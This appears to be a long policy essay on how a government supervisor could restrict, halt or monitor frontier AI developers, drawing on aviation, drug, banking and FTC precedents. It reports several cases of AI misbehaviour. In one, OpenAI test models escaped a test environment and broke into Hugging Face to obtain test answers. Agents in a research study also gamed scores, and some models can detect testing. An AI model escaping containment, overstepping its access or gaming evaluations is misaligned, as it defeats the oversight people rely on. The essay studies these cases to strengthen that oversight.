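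A later BIS rule, dated 16 November 2026, covers another kind of remote access, in which people use computing power in foreign data centres from a distance, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule controls advanced chips and the computing they provide, so it does not settle whether a person who asks a model a question has received an export.

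### Writing an order the developer can carry out

The draft ladder puts a limit on outside users on the third rung and withdrawal of a model on the fourth. Lutnick ordered a limit on users, but the result was a withdrawal. If officials wanted the models taken offline entirely, they should have ordered that openly and justified the harsher step. If they wanted only to keep foreigners out, they chose a restriction that Anthropic could not carry out in an evening.

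The letter of 26 June was much easier to comply with. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", and to its own foreign staff. Mythos 5 had always had a small number of known customers, and the obstacle had been the nationality of their employees. Once Commerce dropped that condition, Anthropic only had to check its accounts against a list of organisations. A list would have been much less useful for Fable 5, which was open to the public. The closest workable restriction for that model was to block the kind of request that worried officials.

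Suppose criminals are using Developer A's flagship to break into computer networks. An order might read:

> Within six hours, Developer A shall block the requests described in Annex 1 on its flagship model, including requests that arrive through resellers. After 14 days, it may answer them only for organisations listed in Annex 2, whose staff may use the model whatever their nationality. If Developer A cannot meet a deadline, it shall tell the supervisor within two hours of receiving this order and propose the closest restriction it can carry out.

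Most of the 30 million users would notice little change, and companies that defend networks would get the blocked functions back within weeks. The supervisor would need to keep Annex 1 confidential if it described how the attacks worked. The last sentence would have been useful in June, when a short exchange might have led to a restriction somewhere between a ban on foreigners and a ban on everyone.

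A developer could abuse that sentence by claiming it can't apply restrictions that it can. The supervisor should therefore find out which restrictions each developer can apply before anything goes wrong. Each developer could file a list of them, with the time each one takes, and demonstrate a few every year in a drill. O'Brien and colleagues already advise developers to write response plans, decide who has authority to act and warn customers in their contracts that restrictions may come. A developer that can only shut its model off would have to do so, which gives it a reason to build more precise restrictions.

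A government that believes it may one day need to exclude foreigners from a model should require identity checks before the model goes on sale, because a developer cannot check millions of passports in 90 minutes. The checks would be expensive, and many lawful users would object to handing over a passport to use a chatbot, but a legislature can debate these drawbacks in advance.

Officials who sign such an order can also use the House members' letter to Lutnick as a checklist. The members asked what tests supported the finding, who had carried them out, who would decide when to restore access, and whether other public models had the same capability. An official who had checked that last point before 12 June would have had to either explain why Commerce was restricting only Anthropic's models or restrict several companies at once.

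## Forbidding new releases

A release ban disrupts the public less than the June order against Anthropic did, because nobody outside the company depends on an unreleased model. For that reason it is on the second rung of the draft ladder, two below withdrawal. But developers often update the models they sell, so a developer under a ban could try to release the forbidden model as an update to an old one.

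### What counts as a release

An order forbidding the release of a new model should also cover any model the developer trains from the new model's weights or on its outputs. Suppose the supervisor bans Developer A from releasing the successor to its flagship, but the order covers only the successor itself. Developer A could fine-tune the successor, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples, and sell the result under another name. It could also train a smaller model on the successor's answers, which is called distillation, or train the flagship on them and call the result an update.

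An old model can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. A developer might connect it to a tool that runs code, or let it work unattended for a week instead of an hour. The order should cover such changes, but it should still allow Developer A to repair the flagship's safeguards when criminals find a way around them.

Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so publishing them needs a separate rule. A statute could require developers to give 30 days' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights, which would leave time to issue a ban.

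For Developer A, an order might read:

> Developer A shall not give anyone outside the company access to Model S, or to any model trained from its weights or on its outputs, except evaluators approved by the supervisor. It shall not publish any model's weights, or give an existing model new tools or longer unattended running times, without written approval. It may install security fixes on existing models if it notifies the supervisor the same day.

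To check that the flagship hasn't changed, an inspector can use a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Developer A would file the hash of the flagship's weights on the day of the order, and the inspector would recompute it on the company's servers. Inspectors should also watch public sites where people compare models, because developers have tested unreleased models there under invented names. Distillation is harder to catch. The inspector would need records of where training data came from, and the computing logs that a compute cap requires would show when the successor had been producing large amounts of text.

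### The grounding of the 737 MAX

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants developers to put their models through technical testing and audits, and the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fails. The best-known recent case of a regulator doing this in aviation is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX.

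A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day and the European regulator followed on 12 March, but the FAA said its own review gave no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after refined satellite data showed that the two planes had climbed and dived in similar ways and investigators found supporting evidence in the wreckage. Its emergency order barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere, and everyone else from flying it in the United States. The order still allowed flights without passengers to move or test the planes.

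Software caused the Boeing 737 MAX crashes by pushing the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had won approval for the MAX as a variant of the 737, which first flew in 1967. It had also made the software more powerful late in development, and some FAA staff who reviewed the plane did not know about the change. An AI supervisor who accepts a developer's word that a model is only an update risks missing a dangerous change in the same way.

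Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, and FAA pilots flew the revised plane in the summer of 2020. On 18 November 2020, the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, rescinded the order after 20 months. Before carrying passengers again, each plane needed the new software, wiring changes and a test flight, and pilots needed new training. The order did not forbid production, and Boeing kept building planes at first. But it had to park about 400 that it couldn't deliver, and it suspended production from January to May 2020. A release ban would likewise leave a developer free to keep training, though a long ban might make the training harder to pay for.

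### Holding a drug trial

The MAX was already carrying passengers, so its grounding was closer to a withdrawal than to a release ban. Drug regulation is a better comparison. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and can usually begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a trial or suspend one that has started.

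Under 21 C.F.R. § 312.42, the FDA can put an early trial on hold if the drug would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the doctors running the trial are unqualified, if the brochure that briefs them is misleading or materially incomplete, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. The FDA can hold a later trial for any of these reasons, and also if the trial's plan is clearly unable to meet its stated objectives. A complete hold stops all trial work under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as one study or one dose.

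The FDA must try to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply. The trial stays on hold until the agency agrees that it may proceed, so a company that keeps giving poor answers can stay on hold indefinitely.

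Anthropic imposed something like a partial hold on itself in April 2026. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that, in the company's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly and gave it to selected partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and repair flaws in their software. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced this, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve briefed the heads of five large banks on the model but published no record of what they said.

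*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that some people dismissed the decision as publicity, but outside tests supported Anthropic's findings. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could fairly reliably carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a head start, but within a month OpenAI had a model with similar abilities.

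Anthropic had to rely on its own judgement because nobody has agreed how well a model must do on such a test before it is unfit for release. Aircraft designers, by contrast, work to a published standard under which a failure that would destroy the plane must be extremely improbable, usually taken to mean about once in a billion flight hours. The FDA expects animal studies before human ones, and a first human trial exposes a few dozen volunteers who have consented to the risk, whereas a popular AI model can reach millions of people on its first day. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft part or a drug.

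### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, because that side loses if neither can show much. It also depends on the standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be. Drug companies and aircraft makers have the burden of proof before their products reach the market, and AI developers would have it under the MONITOR Act's licensing system.

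Anthropic proposed nearly the reverse in a draft bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model by showing that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic presented the bill as a version of proposals it had already published, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

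Critics objected that Commerce would hardly ever win. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. The court would also have to consider the harm blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. The evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Commerce's case would then rest on weak evidence.

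*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard it against abuse. He also wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He wrote that the damage threshold came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, since four months earlier it had lost two models to a letter that gave no explanation.

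Mowshowitz replies that dangerous workplaces are a poor comparison because a mistake with a frontier model may be irreversible. Mowshowitz adds that even in workplace cases, a court can act before hearing from the employer. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an order issued without notice to the employer can last at most five days. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. A five-day order followed by a hearing would largely allow this while still requiring a judge to issue the order.

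The company's use of the California threshold is less convincing. California uses it mainly to define which risks developers must assess and write about in their safety frameworks, where a high number does little harm. If the same number were the condition for blocking a model, officials would have to wait until a disaster was close. Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, but Stanciuc reports that it would bar any other agency from suspending a model. Since the June order was itself an export control, the bill would need to settle whether agencies could still issue such orders.

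Anthropic promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that override state law. Amodei has since proposed a much lower threshold for blocking a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he would let the government block any model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This threshold drops the requirements of imminent harm and a specified number of deaths. Amodei also asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

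*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering an intermediate arrangement in September. The government would block the model, and the developer could then challenge the decision in federal court. The developer would have to start the lawsuit and would lose sales while it waited, but officials would still have to defend their reasons.

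### Testing Developer A's successor

Suppose Developer A has trained the successor and wants to sell it. The table compares approval before release and Anthropic's leaked draft with a rule modelled on the clinical hold. Under that rule, the supervisor must name a specific deficiency, which the developer must then fix.

| What the supervisor knows | Approval before release | Anthropic's leaked draft | Rule like a clinical hold |
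|---|---|---|---|
| Testers got past the safeguards and the model completed a simulated attack on a network. Nobody has been hurt. | Blocked until Developer A fixes the fault | Probably released, because no particular attack is imminent | Blocked until Developer A fixes the fault |
| Testers found nothing but had only four days with the model. | Blocked until the tests are finished | Released | Blocked until the tests are finished |
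| Testers had full access for a month and found nothing, but officials are angry with Developer A over a contract. | Should be approved, but officials can stall | Released | Released, unless officials invent a deficiency |

The leaked draft works best in the last row and poorly in the others. In the first row, Commerce could argue that a serious cyberattack becomes imminent once millions of people can use the model. A judge might accept that, but Commerce would be seeking a ban based on a simulation, against a company whose customers are waiting for the model.

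Approval before release has a different weakness. A developer can't prove a model safe by testing alone, since testers try only the attacks they think of. The law therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough. It might require that skilled testers with full access fail to get past the model's safeguards after a set number of weeks. Ball and Frazier suggest that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release, which is a reasonable starting point.

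The clinical-hold rule suits a ladder best. A supervisor who reaches the second rung already has a specific reason for concern, so requiring a named deficiency adds little burden. A mistaken release could do serious harm before anyone reversed it, whereas a mistaken ban delays a product that nobody uses yet. The same reasoning supports a lower standard of proof for banning the publication of weights, the only release that no order can reverse, and a higher standard for withdrawing a model already in service.

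One risk is that officials can nearly always find some information missing. The FDA publishes what an application must contain, which makes an invented deficiency easier to expose. An AI supervisor should likewise publish the tests it requires before it imposes a hold, and reply to each complete answer from a developer by a fixed date. Thirty days would be slow for a product that may be out of date within months. Ten working days might be feasible if evaluators already knew the model.

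### Models that stay inside the company

Developer A could obey a release ban and still cause a disaster with the unreleased successor. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, came from OpenAI's internal testing. Hugging Face noticed that an autonomous agent had broken in but could not tell which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then identified its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, as the source.

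One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses on commercial models to measure the most the models could do. The models escaped a test environment that OpenAI considered highly isolated and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. A rule requiring strong safeguards at release would not have applied to the prototype. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access.

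A ban on new releases might even increase internal use. If Developer A had set aside chips to serve the successor to customers, it could give those chips to its own researchers instead, who would use the successor throughout the ban to help build the next model. Outsiders would learn little about how the successor behaved, since they couldn't try it.

Amodei's November proposal would let the government block internal deployment as well as commercial release. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each new model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. The wait gives evaluators time to look for faults but leaves little time to deal with any they find. The rule is also voluntary, so the company can drop it at any time.

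The supervisor can close most of the gap by issuing the release ban together with limits on internal access, a measure from the ladder's first rung. The combined order might allow Developer A to use the successor only for testing and for repairing the fault. It should also require separate permission for any test with the safeguards off. Before any such test, outside specialists should try to break out of the test environment. If they succeed, the supervisor should forbid the test and may also have to halt the training.

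## Requiring safety staff and independent monitors

An order that limits what Developer A's staff may do with an unreleased model will fail if nobody inside the company has the time or authority to enforce it. The supervisor may therefore need to require safety staff, and an independent monitor to check on them. Both are on the first rung of the draft ladder. Regulators in other industries often impose such terms through consent orders, because a company can easily obstruct a monitor it never agreed to.

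### How a consent order works

Bank agencies issue cease-and-desist orders under 12 U.S.C. § 1818(b). The agency serves a notice of charges that states the facts and sets a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. Most banks settle before the hearing. The agency sends a draft order, the two sides negotiate the wording and deadlines, and the directors sign, giving up the bank's right to a hearing. The bank avoids a public dispute over its failings, and the agency gets an order it is unlikely to have to defend in court. A contested order takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it, but a consent order can take effect the same day.

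The order can bind the bank, its directors and its employees. It can require the bank to cancel contracts or hire qualified staff whom the agency approves, and it can stay in force until the agency or a court ends it. A bank that disobeys faces daily fines, which Congress set at up to $5,000 for an ordinary breach and up to $1 million for the worst, before adjustments for inflation. In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million and ordered it to repair its risk management and data systems. In July 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined the company another $136 million, about 1.5 percent of its parent's profit for the previous year, because the repairs were behind schedule.

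The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook goes further into how a company makes decisions. Facebook had promised in a 2012 consent order not to mislead users about privacy. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through a quiz app. After a year-long investigation, the FTC (2019) accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. Facebook settled for $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The commissioners approved the settlement 3 to 2, and a federal court approved it in April 2020.

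The new order lasts 20 years. It created a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy, and only that committee can remove the compliance officers who run the privacy programme. Those officers and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must each certify every quarter that the programme complies, and they face personal civil and criminal penalties for false certifications. An outside assessor examines the programme every two years and reports to the committee every quarter. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice. Facebook's managers may not attend the committee's meetings with the assessor, according to JD Supra.

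### Whether monitors change conduct

The 2012 order had also required outside assessments, but they failed. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. Facebook learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data, but the FTC opened its investigation only after the newspaper reports of March 2018. To prevent a repeat, the 2019 order requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions.

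The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, was more critical. Its first report, which Facebook submitted in July 2021, found that the foundations of a privacy programme were in place but that the gaps called for "substantial additional work", according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. The FTC acted on the report in May 2023, proposing to bar Facebook, by then renamed Meta, from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta responded that it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme, Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

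More than three years later, Meta and the FTC are still arguing about whether the FTC can change the order. The commission rejected Meta's objections in January 2025 (discussed in Ferguson 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). That May, an appeals court revived Meta's lawsuit (Bloomberg Law 2025, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*). The government argues that Meta settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex 2026, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*). In November 2026, Meta's lawyer told a federal court that it alone had jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

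Protiviti found the faults, but the FTC could not act quickly on them. An AI consent order should therefore state how the supervisor can amend it, and the statute that authorizes it should name the court that hears appeals. The rules for ending an order should be just as clear. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between the FTC and TikTok, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

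Some monitors are too close to the companies that pay them. Standard Chartered, a British bank, hired Deloitte under a 2004 agreement with US regulators to review how the bank handled suspicious transactions. In 2013 New York's financial regulator found that Deloitte had dropped a recommendation from its report at the bank's request and had shown the bank confidential material about other clients. Deloitte paid $10 million and agreed to take no new consulting work at the state's banks for a year.

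The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and their factories cut pollution. Judging an AI company's safety work is harder than measuring emissions, but a supervisor could choose, pay and check monitors in much the same way.

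### What to require of the developer

A supervisor could set a minimum number of safety staff. US nuclear plants have such a rule. While a single-reactor plant is running, each shift needs at least two senior operators and two other operators, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a senior operator must be in the control room at all times. The commission can accept a smaller crew where the design justifies it. In 2021 it approved a plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small NuScale reactors from one control room.

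Minimum crews make sense at a nuclear plant because operators must watch a process and act within minutes. An AI developer likewise needs people on hand who can halt a training run or cut off an agent when an alarm sounds.

Headcount is now a much weaker measure of safety research, because AI agents do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten faults, such as deception, in small open models. They also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

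The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not refine their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But even a much smaller advantage would make headcount a misleading measure of safety work. A developer with 50 safety researchers and thousands of agents might do more safety research than one with 200 researchers and no agents, yet only the second would satisfy an order to employ 200.

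A requirement to spend a share of computing on safety covers work by both people and AI agents. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent.

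The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it left out any computing OpenAI acquired later. If a company's computing triples every year, 20 percent of today's total will be about 2 percent of the total in two years. An order should instead set a share of the computing a developer uses each month.

A developer could satisfy a spending requirement by running pointless experiments. It would be better to let the safety team claim up to a fixed share, say 10 percent, and let the rest of the company use whatever the team does not need. The monitor could then look for requests that managers refused or delayed, which is easier than judging whether each experiment was worthwhile.

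More staff and computing power won't help if managers ignore what the safety team finds. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An order can require a designated officer's approval for every launch, including the start of internal use, and give that officer the same protection from dismissal as Facebook's compliance officers. But an officer with a large stake in the company may approve launches too readily, so the order should forbid tying the officer's pay to launches or the share price, and require written reasons for each approval.

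The supervisor can also require the developer to finish specific tasks. After the escape, Developer A might have to close the network connection its agents used and then withstand two weeks of breakout attempts by outside specialists. Either people or agents could do the repairs.

Developers and their agents may try to pass the checks without fixing the fault. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. The researchers kept one test hidden from the agents, and a monitor should do the same. If 2.4 percent of a large set of completed tasks were faulty, a random sample of 100 would include at least one faulty task about 91 percent of the time, though the monitor would still have to recognise the fault.

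*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research can contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Chen and colleagues limit their findings to faults that existing tests can measure. Required tasks therefore work best for known faults, and someone with authority over launches still has to look for unknown ones.

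### Choosing and paying the monitor

Developer A should not choose its own monitor. The supervisor could keep a list of qualified firms and assign one at random, excluding any that recently worked for Developer A or a competitor. Few firms understand frontier models, so the list may be short at first. The monitor should also agree not to work for Developer A for two years after the assignment ends, so that it has less reason to please Developer A in the hope of future work.

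Developer A should pay for the monitor through a fund that the supervisor controls, because fees can cause disputes even when the company does not choose the monitor. In 2013 a federal court found that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices and appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor it. Apple objected to his $1,100 hourly rate and his requests to interview its executives, but failed to have him removed. A budget that the supervisor approved each quarter would have avoided part of that dispute. In 2015 the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship because Apple had put meaningful antitrust training and policies in place, so a monitor can be useful even at a hostile company.

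The monitor needs to read internal messages and computing logs, test unreleased models and interview staff without their managers present. Nobody could read all the logs at a frontier developer, so the monitor will need AI tools to search them. These tools should not run on Developer A's own models, which might share the fault under investigation.

The monitor should examine technical material on the company's premises and take none of it away, because Developer A's secrets would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments. Deloitte's disclosures to Standard Chartered are a reason to forbid a monitoring firm from using the same staff at two developers. The public should get a summary without technical secrets, so that outsiders can tell whether the monitor is doing its job.

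The monitor should send its reports to the supervisor and the company's independent directors at the same time. Managers could correct factual errors in writing afterwards, but should not see drafts, because they could ask the monitor to soften them. The monitor should report any immediate danger within hours. The supervisor should decide how to respond to the findings, because a monitor with power over every launch, as the FTC proposed for Meta, would come under great pressure to approve products.

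The supervisor also needs protection from political pressure. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the supervisor shared a monitor's findings in this way, an official could use them against a company the administration disliked. The supervisor should keep a record of everyone outside the agency who sees the findings.

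### A draft order

For Developer A, the main requirement should be to finish the repairs, backed by people with the authority and computing to do it. A consent order might read:

> Developer A must complete the repairs in Annex 1 by the dates given there. The monitor must test each repair by methods Developer A has not seen. Developer A must appoint a safety officer whom the supervisor approves. No new model may enter internal use or go on sale without the safety officer's written consent. Only the independent directors may dismiss the safety officer, and only after giving the supervisor 14 days' notice. The safety officer may claim up to 10 percent of the computing Developer A uses each month. At least two qualified people, each able to halt any job, must be on duty whenever agents are running in training or testing. The monitor must report to the supervisor and the independent directors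 within 60 days, and every 60 days after that. Developer A must pay $1 million for each day it misses a deadline. The supervisor may amend this order after notice and a hearing.

Because Developer A agrees to the daily payment when it signs, the supervisor is less likely to face the kind of jury-trial challenge that the securities regulator lost in *SEC v. Jarkesy*. A company this size might still decide that paying costs less than complying, so a long breach should move the company up the ladder. If Developer A refuses to sign, the supervisor must be ready to hold a hearing and impose similar terms. Otherwise, the company has little reason to negotiate.

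### The White House accord

Six companies have already promised some of these measures. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives their reports.

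The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the directors' committee is less firm. Each company "will aim to have" it meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

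President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The table compares the accord with the draft order.

| Question | White House accord | Draft order |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outside checker? | The company | The supervisor |
| When are the first findings due? | No date | Within 60 days |
| Who receives them? | A committee of the company's board | The supervisor and the independent directors |
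| What happens if the company misses a deadline? | No stated penalty | $1 million a day, and possibly a higher rung |

The task force has used stronger language than the accord. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The FTC might also be able to sue a company that falsely told the public it had kept its promises, since that could be a deceptive practice. But Duball notes that the FTC was not among the agencies Trump named when asked who would deal with misuse of AI.

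The accord could still make a later order faster to carry out. If Developer A had signed it, it would already have an internal team and a board committee, so the supervisor could give them duties and legal protection instead of waiting months for the company to create them. Developer A would probably propose its existing auditor as the monitor. The supervisor should refuse, because that firm would already depend on Developer A for fees and might have to criticise its own earlier work.

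## Replacing senior management

Safety officers and monitors can't fix much at Developer A if its chief executive keeps overruling them. The supervisor may then need to remove the executive, a measure on the third rung of the draft ladder. Current US law doesn't let officials do this over a safety failure, and none of the four bills in Congress would. Bank agencies can remove executives at failing banks or for misconduct.

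### Failing banks and dishonest bankers

Under prompt corrective action, an agency can change the management of a significantly undercapitalised bank without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. According to the U.S. Code, it can order a new election for the board, make the bank dismiss directors or senior officers, or make it hire qualified replacements, whom the agency may insist on approving. The agency can order the dismissal only of people who had been in office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalised, which protects managers who joined recently to fix the bank's problems. Another part of the U.S. Code gives the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the same three powers.

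Removal for misconduct has a much stricter test. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1818(e), as published by the Federal Reserve, the person must have broken a law or an order, engaged in an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank. The conduct must also have harmed the bank, put its depositors at risk or benefited the person, and it must have involved dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

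| | Dismissal from a failing bank | Removal for misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The dismissed person must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover | The agency must prove the misconduct, its effect and the dishonesty or disregard |
| Hearing | Within 30 days of a petition, which the person must file within 10 days | 30 to 60 days after the agency serves notice |
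| Decision | Within 60 days of the hearing | Within 90 days of the case going to the agency for a final decision |
| Until then | The person is out of office | The person stays unless the agency suspends them, and can ask a court to lift a suspension |
| Afterwards | The person can work at another bank | The person can't work at any insured bank without regulators' written consent |

In 1984, before Congress wrote the rule for failing banks, the FDIC rescued Continental Illinois, one of the largest US banks, and replaced its two top executives. The new leaders were John Swearingen, a retired oil company chairman, and William Ogden, a former vice-chairman of Chase Manhattan. The bank survived, and the FDIC sold its last shares in the bank in 1991.

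Removal for misconduct can come too late to help the bank. In January 2020, the OCC banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million over the sham accounts. Stumpf had resigned in October 2016, so the ban punished him and warned other bankers but did not change how Wells Fargo was run.

An AI supervisor would need both powers but couldn't copy either exactly. The 180-day rule wouldn't work because no capital ratio fixes the day on which an AI developer began to fail. A statute could instead cover whoever was in charge when the developer made the decision that led to the fault. A dismissed head of research would have a better argument for reinstatement than most bankers, because few other people might understand the model well enough to repair it. The FDIC could hire a banker from Chase to run Continental, but an AI supervisor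 would find few qualified candidates outside Developer A's direct rivals.

### Who controls the boards of AI companies

A company's charter can't override a federal statute, but it determines who votes in a new board election and who picks the next chief executive. The same order to replace senior management could therefore work at one developer and fail at another.

Senior management would be hardest to replace at SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May before it sold shares to the public, describes Class B shares, controlled by Elon Musk, that carry ten votes each and the right to elect most of the board. According to Fortune (2026), this arrangement would give Musk 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity, and only a vote of Class B holders could remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In their *Letter to SpaceX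 re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who oversee large public pension funds, objected that Musk was "essentially unfireable without his own consent".

If a supervisor ordered a new board election at SpaceX, Musk could elect the same directors again. If it dismissed him as chief executive, his directors would choose the successor. The misconduct rule for banks addresses this by forbidding a banned person to vote for a director. An AI statute could do the same and give that person's votes to a neutral trustee during the ban. Musk also runs rocket and satellite businesses that the US government relies on, so an order about AI safety should remove him only from decisions about xAI.

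Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November.

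A supervisor could ask Anthropic's trustees to replace directors who ignored an order, which they could do without the founders' votes. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that the trustees have no authority over daily management. Before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tied board vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). A dismissal order should therefore bar executives from voting on their own removal.

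Removing several of Anthropic's founders could change who controls the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The trust would still choose most of the board, and public shareholders would gain the founders' votes. A supervisor should work out such effects before signing a removal order, which might otherwise transfer control of a company by accident.

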